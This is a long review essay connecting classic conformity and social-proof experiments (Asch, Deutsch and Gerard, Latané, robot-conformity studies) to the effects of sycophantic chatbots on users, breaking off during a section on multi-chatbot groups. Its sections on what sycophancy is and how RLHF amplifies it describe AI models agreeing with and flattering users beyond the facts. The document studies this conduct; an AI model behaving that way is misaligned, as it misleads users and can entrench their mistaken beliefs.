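# What conformity and social-proof research predicts about persuasion by agreeable AI

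## Why an agreeing chatbot differs from a group that disagrees

Conformity means changing what one says, does or believes to match other people. Social psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1930s, and in the best-known ones, one person faces a group that disagrees with him. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which a student judged the lengths of lines while seated among confederates who all gave the same plainly wrong answer aloud. Many students gave that answer too.

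A sycophantic chatbot puts its user in the opposite position from someone facing a group that disagrees. In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. Someone who asks such a chatbot whether she was right in a quarrel gets one opinion instead of many, and it supports her side. She faces no group pressure to change her mind, and she could hardly conform to the chatbot's opinion because she already holds it.

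Asch's results therefore do not carry over directly, but the explanations for them may. Psychologists have a fairly good account of why other people's judgments influence people, and some of those reasons still apply when the other party is a single machine that agrees.

### Why people follow others

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gives the standard distinction between two kinds of social influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations to win their approval or avoid their disapproval. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives an example of informational influence, in which a traveller follows the other passengers off a plane because he assumes they know the way to the baggage carousel.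 Someone who starts smoking to impress friends is under normative influence, because he wants their approval and isn't relying on their knowledge of tobacco.

Social proof, which is close to informational influence, means treating what others do or think as a sign of what is right or good. In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who popularised the term, gives the example of hotel guests who reused their towels more when a sign mentioned that most people who had stayed in the room did so. Cialdini says "multiple others and similar others" strengthen the effect. A chatbot is one source, and it is not obvious whom it resembles.

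Deutsch and Gerard tested their distinction on 101 students at New York University, using Asch's task. Each student judged 18 sets of lines twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. On 24 of the 36 judgments, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while rigged lights showed the supposed answers of three other students. Another group also sat behind partitions but believed that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. In three more versions, the students wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

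| How the students answered | Students | Mean errors matching the group (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymously | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymously, with a group prize for accuracy | 15 | 12.47 |
| Anonymously, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymously, after writing an answer on an unsigned sheet | 11 | 1.37 |
| Anonymously, after writing an answer on a signed sheet | 13 | 1.38 |

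Anonymity reduced the errors, but many remained. In Asch's work, people who judged such lines alone averaged less than one error, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the anonymous students were taking the others' answers as information. The figure of 5.92 probably overstates this influence, because some students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers. The prize rewarded accuracy but doubled the errors. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while none of the students without a prize did. Deutsch and Gerard read the increase as normative, because a prize does not make strangers better at judging lines. The difference between the groups was large, although the groups were small.

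In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who had written their judgments on paper were much harder to sway, whether or not they had signed the sheet. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each answer had a weaker effect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with a lasting record felt that others could see what they had written. People who type an opinion into a chatbot have also put it in writing. That commitment helps them keep their view when a group disagrees, but when a chatbot agrees, both the commitment and the agreement favor keeping it.

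Deutsch and Gerard described someone who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he has learned from experience to trust gives a different answer. He might well change his mind, they wrote, but one could hardly call the influence normative. By this reasoning, a chatbot should influence people mainly through the information it supplies. But a chatbot is more sociable than a measuring instrument. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems, cites earlier work in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it. According to the same paper, normative pressure from machines is generally weaker than from people, but it can grow when the machine looks or behaves more like a human.

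### Saying and believing

A person can go along with a group and privately think it wrong. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls an experiment he published in 1953 on this difference. Schoolchildren heard a talk that contradicted their opinions about comic books, then wrote essays giving their views. The experimenter pressed one group to support the speaker and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward for doing so. The other group had much more freedom. The children under pressure wrote more conforming essays, but questionnaires before and after the talk showed that the freer children changed their attitudes more.

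Kelman distinguished three kinds of influence. Compliance depends on the other party's power to reward or punish, and lasts only while that party is watching. Identification depends on an attractive relationship with the source. Internalization depends on the source's credibility, and the resulting belief persists when the source is gone. Most chatbots have little power to reward or punish users, who can leave at any time. So if a chatbot changes what users say, there is a fair chance it has also changed what they think, because they find it credible or like it.

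In their 2004 review of the field, Cialdini and Goldstein accepted informational and normative influence as distinct concepts but found them hard to separate in practice. New employees, for example, copy their colleagues both to fit in and because the colleagues presumably know the job.

### What counts as sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Under this definition, a chatbot that confirms a correct sum is not sycophantic.

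Checking a chatbot's answers against the truth works well for arithmetic but badly for quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), who use the broader term "social sycophancy" in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that personal questions often have no ground truth to check an answer against. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also distinguishes agreement, which is whether the chatbot adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the position or the person. A chatbot can call an essay brilliant while disputing its thesis. Researchers have measured all of these things under the name "sycophancy", so two studies that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

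The word "sycophancy" also suggests a motive, because human flatterers usually want something from someone above them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that chatbot sycophancy instead comes from training data and training objectives, and that it extends to all topics and users.

### How training encourages it

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If raters like answers that agree with them, this training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

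To test whether raters enjoy agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an existing set of ratings and had a language model compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

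Training can turn a slight preference into a marked habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process in which

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose that before training, a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and each endorsement scores one point more than each correction. Training raises that share to about 54% with β = 1 and about 76% with β = 2. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake before training would barely change.

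How much raters favour agreement is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. In that set, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two sets were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and much of the preference was for agreement in cases where it was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries in another project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other influences that increase agreement. For example, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about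 7 points across 14 models. Human ratings therefore explain some of the sycophancy, but probably less than the early account suggested.

### Seven predictions

The older research on conformity, flattery and persuasion yields seven predictions that experiments with chatbots can test:

1. A lone opponent exerts little pressure.
2. A lone ally helps a person resist a majority.
3. Influence grows with the number of sources that people see as independent.
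4. Praise wins liking and trust, even when unearned.
5. Agreement makes opinions more extreme and people more certain of them.
6. People choose sources that agree with them.
7. Where influence is informational, content matters more than who speaks.

Some of these predictions apply to a single chatbot more easily than others. Cialdini and Goldstein report that people grow more confident in their beliefs about other groups the more widely they think others share those beliefs. This supports the prediction about certainty, but it concerns agreement among many people. One chatbot is weak evidence of consensus unless users think it represents everyone whose writing it was trained on. The prediction about content also needs qualifying, because Kelman's work ties lasting belief change to credibility, so good facts may have no effect if people distrust the source.

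The predictions can also conflict, as when a chatbot warmly endorses a user's leaning but mentions three facts against it. The user should become more extreme if agreement drives opinion, but could move back towards the middle if content does.

### What the experiments measure, and against what

Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale, and certainty is how sure the person is of it. A person can be certain without being extreme, for example by being completely sure that a moderate gun law is best. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before they talked to a chatbot. Neither measure shows whether the opinion is correct, which researchers can check only where a question has a right answer.

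In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) study how chatbots affect decisions. They ask participants which way they are leaning on a task before some of them consult a chatbot. One task is to divide money with another person. Suppose that, without a chatbot, those who lean towards generosity give $5 on average and those who lean towards keeping the money give $2, a gap of $3. If the averages after a chat are $5.50 and $1.50, the gap has grown to $4, and the chatbot has caused divergence. If they are $4.50 and $2.50, the gap has shrunk to $2, which is convergence. Dividing these changes by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, lets us compare tasks with different scales.

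These numbers mean little without a no-chat control, a group that decides without talking to any chatbot. Suppose people rate their willingness to apologise after a quarrel on a seven-point scale, and the average is 3 after talking to an agreeing chatbot and 5 after talking to one that challenges them. The agreeing chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise. But if people who talk to no chatbot also average 3, the agreeing chatbot may have had no effect, and the challenging one may account for the whole difference. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this point about the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one. Such a comparison shows that the chatbot's manner matters, but not how people would have decided without AI.

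Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. Their three-week study adds a challenging chatbot and a group with no AI. The neutral chatbot cannot replace the no-AI group because it still presents several points of view, which may change people's minds. Researchers often instruct a model to side with the user on everything, which may make it agree far more than a default chatbot, meaning a commercial model with no instructions to agree or disagree more than usual. An effect found with the instructed model shows what sycophancy can do, but measuring the effect of the products people already use requires comparing the default chatbot with no chat.

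## Asch's line experiments: one opponent and one ally

The first two predictions, that a lone opponent exerts little pressure and that a lone ally helps a person resist a majority, come from the line experiments Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s. Most accounts focus on the students who agreed with a whole group's obvious mistake, but Asch also ran versions with a single opponent and versions in which one other person broke with the group. These versions are a better guide to a chatbot's influence than the famous experiment, because a chatbot is a single voice.

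### The procedure

For the experiments in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch recruited male college students as confederates, usually six to nine per session, and rehearsed them once. He told them to announce their answers clearly, not to argue, and not to look straight at the real subject or act surprised at his answers. One of them then fetched the subject, a fellow student, telling him that an experiment on vision was about to start and needed one more person. The confederates left him the second-to-last seat, so he heard nearly all of them answer before his turn.

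One card showed a single vertical line, and another showed three lines numbered 1 to 3. The task was to call out the number of the line that matched the single one. Everyone answered correctly in the first two rounds. In the third, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was three quarters of an inch too long. They gave unanimous wrong answers in 12 of the 18 rounds, with errors of up to an inch and three quarters, and answered correctly in the other six to seem trustworthy. After about 20 minutes, the experimenter interviewed the student and explained the deception.

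Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong in fewer than 1% of the same 12 judgments. The 123 students who faced the confederates were wrong in 36.8%. Of those 123, 29 never gave a wrong answer and six were wrong in all 12 rounds. The error rate also varied by round, from 17.1% in the first critical round to 54.5% in the fourth. Asch stressed that most answers were correct, and concluded that the lines the students saw influenced their answers more than the group did.

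In the interviews, which Asch summarised in his Scientific American article, students gave several reasons for yielding. Some quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some of those who held out also came to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who had yielded underestimated how often he had done so. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a group, or a chatbot, has influenced them.

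### How much one opponent counts

In another series, Asch varied the number of confederates. A single opponent had almost no effect, with students giving the wrong answer 3.6% of the time. The rate was 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and adding more, even up to 15, barely changed it. tutor2u's *Conformity*, a set of study notes, gives slightly lower rates from Asch's first report in 1951, 3% for one opponent and 12.8% for two.

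These figures are awkward for the best-known formula about group size. The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed that social influence follows

I = sN^t

where I is the amount of influence, N is the number of people exerting it, s is the influence of one person in that situation, and t is an exponent below 1. Because t is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, for example, four people have twice the influence of one, and it takes 16 to have four times as much. The first person always adds the most.

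Asch's results allow a simple check. If the formula held, the step from one opponent to two would give

t = ln(13.6 / 3.6) / ln(2) ≈ 1.9

which is well above 1. The 1951 rates give about 2.1, and so does the step from two opponents to three in the 1955 figures. Only from three to four does t fall below 1, to about 0.3. For the first few opponents, then, influence in Asch's experiment grew faster and faster, which is the opposite of what the formula requires.

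Latané and Wolf acknowledge the problem in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (1981). They suggest that Asch's students trusted their eyes enough to need considerable pressure before yielding, so the first two opponents weakened their resistance without yet changing many answers. That is plausible, but the formula has no term for such a threshold.

Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve in 1984, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off. For one person facing a group, it is

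share of maximum influence = exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175))

On this curve, one opponent has 23% of the maximum influence, two have 66% and three have 90%. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) plots both formulas, scaled to give similar results for three opponents. The table compares the formulas' values with Asch's 1955 results.

| Opponents | Wrong answers in Asch's experiment (%) | Latané's formula (%) | Tanford and Penrod's curve (%) |
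|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 28 | 22 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 35.1 | 38 | 32 |
| 7 | 37.1 | 49 | 33 |
| 15 | 31.2 | 70 | 33 |

The S-shaped curve is much closer at both ends, though it still overstates the effect of one or two opponents. (Bond prints its exponent as 1.75 in one place and as 1.175 elsewhere. The larger value would fit Asch's result for two opponents worse.)

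Relying too heavily on Asch's exact rates would be unwise because, as Bond points out, Asch's reports disagree about how many confederates he used. The 1951 paper gives the largest group as 16, while a 1952 reprint gives it as 10 to 15. The 1951 paper also reports 50 students facing a majority of eight, a size missing from the 1955 results.

Bond pooled 125 experiments that used Asch's line task with one person against a unanimous group, and measured the effect in standard deviations of the number of errors. When people answered aloud and face to face, one opponent had an effect of −0.17, close to zero, and three had an effect of 0.86. One opponent had a larger effect when people sat in separate booths and learned the others' supposed answers from a panel of lights. The effect was 0.61 when people thought the others would see their answers, and 0.40 when the answers were private. Each booth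 figure comes from a single experiment, so the evidence is weak, but someone typing to a chatbot is more like a student in a booth than one answering in a full classroom.

For majorities of two or more, Bond found that none of the curves fitted appreciably better than a straight line. The dispute over the shape is therefore largely about how much a single opponent sways people, which few experimenters have tested.

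### When the answer is not in plain sight

A single person has more influence on questions of opinion. Latané and Wolf describe an experiment in which Latané and Davis had 1,008 students on the Ohio State University campus fill in a questionnaire about local newspapers. Each of its four pages had a question, such as whether the sports coverage was adequate, and students answered by signing their names in a "Yes" or a "No" column. On many pages, the researchers had already put between one and 12 signatures in one column and left the other empty.

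A single earlier signature swayed 20% of those who would otherwise have signed in the other column. Each further signature added less, a pattern that I = 24N^0.38 described well. The formula fails on Asch's lines but works here, where the first person does have the most influence.

The likely reason is that the students at Ohio State had no line in front of them to check. Bond cites an experiment in which Campbell and Fairey (1989) varied how good a look students got at a display of dots before estimating how many there were. When students had little chance to look and the other answers were only moderately wrong, the first person's answer made the biggest difference. When they had a good look and the other answers were far off, going from one person to three mattered more. Campbell and Fairey argued that the first person supplies most of the information and later ones largely repeat it.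 Social pressure grows as more people join, because people are used to disagreeing with one person but find it uncomfortable to disagree with several.

A lone chatbot that contradicts its user should therefore have little effect only when she can plainly see the answer. If it contradicts her about whether she treated a friend fairly, Asch's 3.6% doesn't apply, and the 20% from the newspaper questionnaire is probably a better estimate.

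### Replications

Asch's main result has held up well. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each person sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines. On the six sets where the confederates answered wrongly, students who were not paid for accuracy were wrong 33% of the time, while those who earned one Swiss franc per correct answer were wrong 25% of the time.

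Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce conformity. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a prize for the most accurate group doubled the errors, but the Bern students earned their money individually and had no obligation to the others. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want the right answer and cannot work it out themselves have good reason to follow others, and many people consult chatbots in that situation.

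The Bern students also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates' answers. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Because it compares students pushed towards "yes" with students pushed towards "no", the shift from what they would have said alone must be smaller. On the Ohio State questionnaire, 68% of people signed in the column that already had signatures and 32% in the empty one, a gap of 36 points. The questions and the decades differ, but on these matters of opinion, strangers' signatures apparently had about as much influence as five people in the room.

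Other replications mostly agree. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists both the Bern experiment and one by Ušto and colleagues (2019) as successes. In the 2019 experiment, students in Bosnia and Herzegovina followed the majority in 35.4% of critical rounds.

Mori and Arai (2010) tried to test conformity without confederates, whose acting might reveal the deception. According to Franzen and Mader, participants in Japan wore polarised sunglasses that let them see different lines in the same display, so the people in the majority sincerely reported what they saw. The 16 women in the minority position conformed about as much as Asch's students, and the 10 men did not conform at all. In *Conformity*, Adetula, Adetula and colleagues instead describe 104 students who worked at computers and saw preprogrammed answers. On either account,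 the study suggests that conformity can occur without actors, but groups of 16 and 10 are too small to show that women and men differ.

The largest summary is a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith. Franzen and Mader report that the average error rate in its 44 strict replications was 25%, so Asch's own 36.8% was above average. Adetula and colleagues count 133 studies in the full analysis, 116 of them from the United States and Europe. Conformity was higher in collectivist cultures and declined over the decades.

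### What one ally does

In Asch's other important variation, the student had a partner, who was either another real subject or a confederate told to answer correctly every time. Asch reports in his Scientific American article that students with a partner made a quarter as many errors as those who faced a unanimous group. Latané and Wolf instead report that the error rate fell from 33% to 13%, and tutor2u gives a rate of 5% for a version in which one confederate always answered correctly. By any of these figures, having one ally reduced errors by at least 60%.

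That drop is larger than the number of people on each side would suggest. In another study that Latané and Wolf describe, participants read one-word descriptions of a person, each from a different acquaintance, and rated how much they would like him. When the descriptions conflicted, participants seemed to subtract the weaker side's influence from the stronger side's. Suppose Asch's students followed the same rule, with seven opponents and t = 0.5. The majority then exerts √7, or about 2.6, times the force of one person, and an ally subtracts 1. The pressure falls by 38%, well short of the drop Asch observed.

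Asch thought the ally was so effective because he destroyed the group's unanimity. To test this, he had one confederate disagree with the majority but also give a wrong answer. In some sessions the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the right length. Errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were the same smaller mistake the dissenter made. In other sessions the dissenter's answer was further off than the majority's, and errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a partner who answered correctly.

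An ally doesn't have to agree with a person to help them resist a group. The students in these experiments could see the right answer, and perhaps they only needed to learn that they could disagree. According to Latané and Wolf, later work by Vernon Allen and John Levine supported only part of Asch's view that breaking the consensus is what matters.

An ally with poor judgment can also help people resist the majority. Allen and Levine (1971) gave participants a partner in thick glasses who complained that he had trouble seeing the lines. A Macmillan textbook reports that his dissent still reduced conformity. If allies helped only by supplying evidence, he should have made little difference.

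Asch also looked at what happens when support ends. In one series the partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of the 27 students were completely independent while he did so. When he then joined the majority, the students' errors rose at once to about the level of people who had never had a partner, so having resisted the group earlier did not help them keep resisting it. In another version the partner left, having said beforehand that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose again, but less sharply, and some of the benefit of having a partner lasted after he left.

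The students liked their partners and said that they inspired confidence. But they denied that the partner was the reason for their independence.

### A machine as the ally

Someone whose friends all think she should apologise is in roughly the position of Asch's student. If she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and it agrees with her, the group is no longer unanimous. The ally experiments predict that she will then find it easier to keep disagreeing with her friends, and the result with the partner in thick glasses suggests that this could happen even if she doubts the chatbot's judgment. After she closes the chat, she is in a similar position to the student whose partner left to see the dean, so some of the effect should last until she next meets her friends. If the chatbot changes sides when she repeats their arguments, she may find it no easier to disagree with them than if she had never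 asked.

A chatbot may be a less effective ally than Asch's human partner. The partner disagreed with the group in front of everyone, so he shared any embarrassment, which a chatbot does not. His dissent was also informative because he could have gone along with the others, whereas a user who knows that a chatbot sides with everybody learns little when it sides with her. If allies help mainly by providing evidence, a chatbot that its user recognises as sycophantic should be nearly useless, but it could work quite well if hearing any second voice against the group is enough.

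The prediction is also less clear when the opponent is a single expert. In Asch's experiments the ally broke a group's unanimity, which doesn't exist when a patient disagrees with one doctor. A patient who disagrees with several doctors is closer to the original experiment, but Asch made sure that the majority was wrong, so students who resisted it gave the right answer. Doctors who agree with one another are often right, so a chatbot that helps a patient hold out against them may be helping her keep a mistaken belief. She also cannot check the answer by looking, as Asch's students could.

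No published experiment seems to have tested a robot or chatbot as the lone ally of a person facing a human majority, so these predictions are extrapolated from research on human partners. Researchers could easily test this by taking people who disagree with a unanimous group and giving some no ally, some a human ally and some a chatbot. They could tell some of the people with a chatbot that it agrees with every user. The group should be right on half the questions. The results would show whether a chatbot can serve as an ally, and whether its support helps people stick to wrong answers as much as to right ones.

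## Crowds, robots and groups of chatbots: how many voices a machine counts for

In Asch's experiments, one opponent had almost no effect and three had a large one. The third prediction, which is more general, is that influence grows with the number of sources that people see as independent. Applying it to chatbots requires knowing how many independent sources people take them to be. A chatbot is a single machine, but it learned from the writing of a great many people, and anyone can put the same question to three chatbots and get three answers.

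### Crowds outside the laboratory

In 1969 Stanley Milgram had groups of actors stop on a busy New York street and stare up at a window. The more actors there were, the more passers-by copied them. Popular accounts made this into a story about a tipping point at which almost everyone suddenly joins in. As Yong (2012) reports in *What are you looking at?*, Andrew Gallup and colleagues tested that idea on a shopping street in Oxford. Between one and 15 actors stared for a minute at a camera on a building, and software tracked where each pedestrian looked.

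In *Visual attention and the acquisition of information in human crowds*, Gallup, Hale and colleagues tracked 3,325 pedestrians across two experiments. In one, an average of 27% of passers-by looked the same way as actors placed in the crowd. The share rose gradually with the number of actors and levelled off well short of everyone. This supports Milgram's basic finding that larger groups draw more people to look, but gaze-copying was too weak to produce the tipping point that a more dramatic reading of his result implies.

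The copying looked more informational than normative. Pedestrians walking towards the actors were about half as likely to look up as those behind or beside them, even though the actors could see them and might have judged them for not looking. Yong takes this as a sign that social pressure didn't cause the copying. Another possible explanation for the difference is that people facing the actors had to turn round to see what the actors were staring at.

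The research behind Cialdini's hotel towel example has held up less well. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) describes the original experiments, which Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius published in 2008. For 80 days, guests at an American hotel found one of two cards in the bathroom. One card asked them to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, and 35.1% did. The other added that almost 75% of guests took part, and 44.1% did. In a second experiment, 49.3% of guests reused their towels when the card attributed the 75% figure to previous guests in the same room, compared with 42.8% for cards about other groups and 37.2% for the environmental appeal.

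Later experiments gave mixed results. At an American resort, with almost 400 observations per card, Schultz and colleagues found that a statement about what other guests did had no effect by itself. It worked only when the card also mentioned that guests thought saving energy was important. In Austria and Switzerland, Reese and colleagues found that guests who read the same-room card used 1.05 towels per day, while those who read the card about hotel guests in general used 1.63. Guests who read the environmental appeal used 1.32.

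Bohner and Schlüter rotated five cards among the five floors of a German hotel for five weeks and recorded 724 cases. Towel reuse was 83.7% with the environmental appeal and 81.9% with the cards about other guests. It was lower with the same-room cards than with the general ones (78.0% against 85.6%), the reverse of the 2008 result. With reuse already above 80%, the cards had little room to improve it. Still, the claim that 75% of guests reuse their towels should have been higher than most readers expected, because local people in a pilot survey guessed 46% on average.

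Statisticians have disagreed about how strong this evidence is. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) combined seven towel experiments and concluded that the data were 37 times more likely if the messages worked than if they did not. Van der Linden and Chryst (2017), in *No Need for Bayes Factors*, used the same data to estimate that the messages raised reuse from about 50% to 56%, with a 95% probability that the true gain is between 2.5 and 9.5 percentage points. Both analyses treated the guests of different hotels much as if they belonged to one large experiment. According to Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016), Carlsson and colleagues objected to this, used a method that allows for differences between studies, and found "at best weak evidence" of an effect. Their approach is safer because reuse in the German hotel was about twice as high as in the American one. Social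 proof may increase towel reuse in some hotels, but the original nine-point gain is a poor guide to its usual effect.

### A single vote

These experiments all cited or displayed a crowd. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of one stranger's vote, which is closer to a lone chatbot's approval. For five months they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site. MIT News reports that a false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also enough corrective up-votes to cancel the effect. The up-vote effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news.

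*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit. A program randomly gave 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, and recorded their scores four days later. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not reliably raise a comment's. Down-votes lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

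The Reddit result is harder to interpret because Reddit ranks posts by score. An early up-vote moves a post up the page, where more people see it and may vote for it regardless of what others thought. The site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time, so its 32% figure is better evidence that one vote changes people's judgment. The 2013 finding that an up-vote influences later voters has held up in part, but the finding that people correct unfair down-votes may be true only of that site.

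Glenski and Weninger also mention a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own. Asch's students similarly underestimated the group's influence.

### Many sources or one source repeated

Numbers matter to a sensible listener because independent advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that either answer is equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

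0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

With five such advisers, the chance is about 99%. But if the others only repeat the first, the chance is still 70%.

People do take the connection between advisers into account when it is obvious. In 1977 David Wilder had participants hear six people's opinions about a legal case. The opinions swayed participants more when he presented the six as two groups of three, or as three groups of two, than as a single group. This is probably because members of one group may have influenced each other, which makes their agreement less informative. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, once several people look like a group, adding more members does little to increase their influence.

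People are much worse at noticing that separate reports rest on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which agreeing sources drew on independent primary sources, with a false one, in which they all relied on the same one. In its four experiments, people were equally confident in the conclusion either way. Wilder's participants could see that they were listening to a group, whereas someone who reads several reports has to trace where each one got its information. Perhaps people count the speakers they can tell apart and seldom check where those speakers got their information.

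Some users may count a chatbot as one adviser with one opinion. Others may take its answer as a summary of what people in general think, so that its agreement acts as social proof from a crowd. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbot advice shifts beliefs about what other people choose, which suggests that at least some users take it the second way. A direct test would tell some users that a chatbot gives its own opinion and others that it reflects the writing of millions, but no such experiment seems to exist.

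Sycophancy makes the counting problem worse. A woman who describes a quarrel to three chatbots and hears from each that she was right could easily count three supporters. But if each chatbot agreed because her description made clear which answer she wanted, all three opinions originated with her.

### Robots in place of Asch's confederates

Researchers can test whether machines can exert group pressure at all by having robots replace the confederates in Asch's experiment. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI), which have produced conflicting results.

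Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) tested conformity to a group of NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Participants judged lines and gave the past tense of verbs, and some items were ambiguous. They conformed to a group of humans but not to the robots.

Vollmer and colleagues (2018) also used a line-judgment task and NAO robots, with 20 people in each condition. Adults yielded to human confederates, as in Asch's work, but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine judged the lines noticeably worse when the robots answered wrongly.

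By contrast, people followed robots in an experiment by Salomons and colleagues (2018). Three small MyKeepon robots played a version of the picture game *Dixit*, in which no answer is objectively right. Participants matched the robots' answers far more often when they heard those answers before giving their own than when they heard them afterwards. They stopped conforming once the robots had lost credibility.

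The type of task explains part of the conflict. Adults can judge a line for themselves, so a robot's opinion could change their answers only through social pressure, and robots apparently exert little of that on adults. In the *Dixit* game, people could not see a correct answer and had some reason to treat the robots' choices as a hint. *More Isn't Always Better* cites other work with the same pattern, in which people conform less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks but show stronger informational conformity to robots on uncertain ones, such as judging emotions. In the experiment by Salomons and colleagues, the robots lost influence along with credibility. This also looks like informational conformity, because a person who yields only to fit in need not think that the group is right.

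Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Brandstetter and colleagues included ambiguous items and their robots still had no effect. Perhaps people saw no reason why a robot should know the past tense of a verb better than they did. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, suggest instead that the robots had no effect because they only announced opinions and hardly interacted with anyone.

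In two other line experiments, some adults did conform to robots. Elson and colleagues (2022) showed 119 young adults a simulated video call with seven NAO robots. About 52% never conformed, roughly twice the share among Asch's students, but nearly half yielded at least once. Most of the yielding came in the first half of the 18 rounds, perhaps because participants learned that the robots were unreliable or because the novelty wore off. Qin and colleagues (2022) reported that adults showed some tendency to conform even to a single NAO robot, which is surprising because one human opponent barely affected Asch's students. With groups as small as 20, a modest effect of robots on adults could easily appear in one experiment and not in the next.

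### One chatbot, three or five

Chatbots can discuss a question instead of just calling out answers, and researchers can easily add more of them. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 adults discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The scripted arguments were the same however many chatbots there were, with groups of three or five taking turns to present them.

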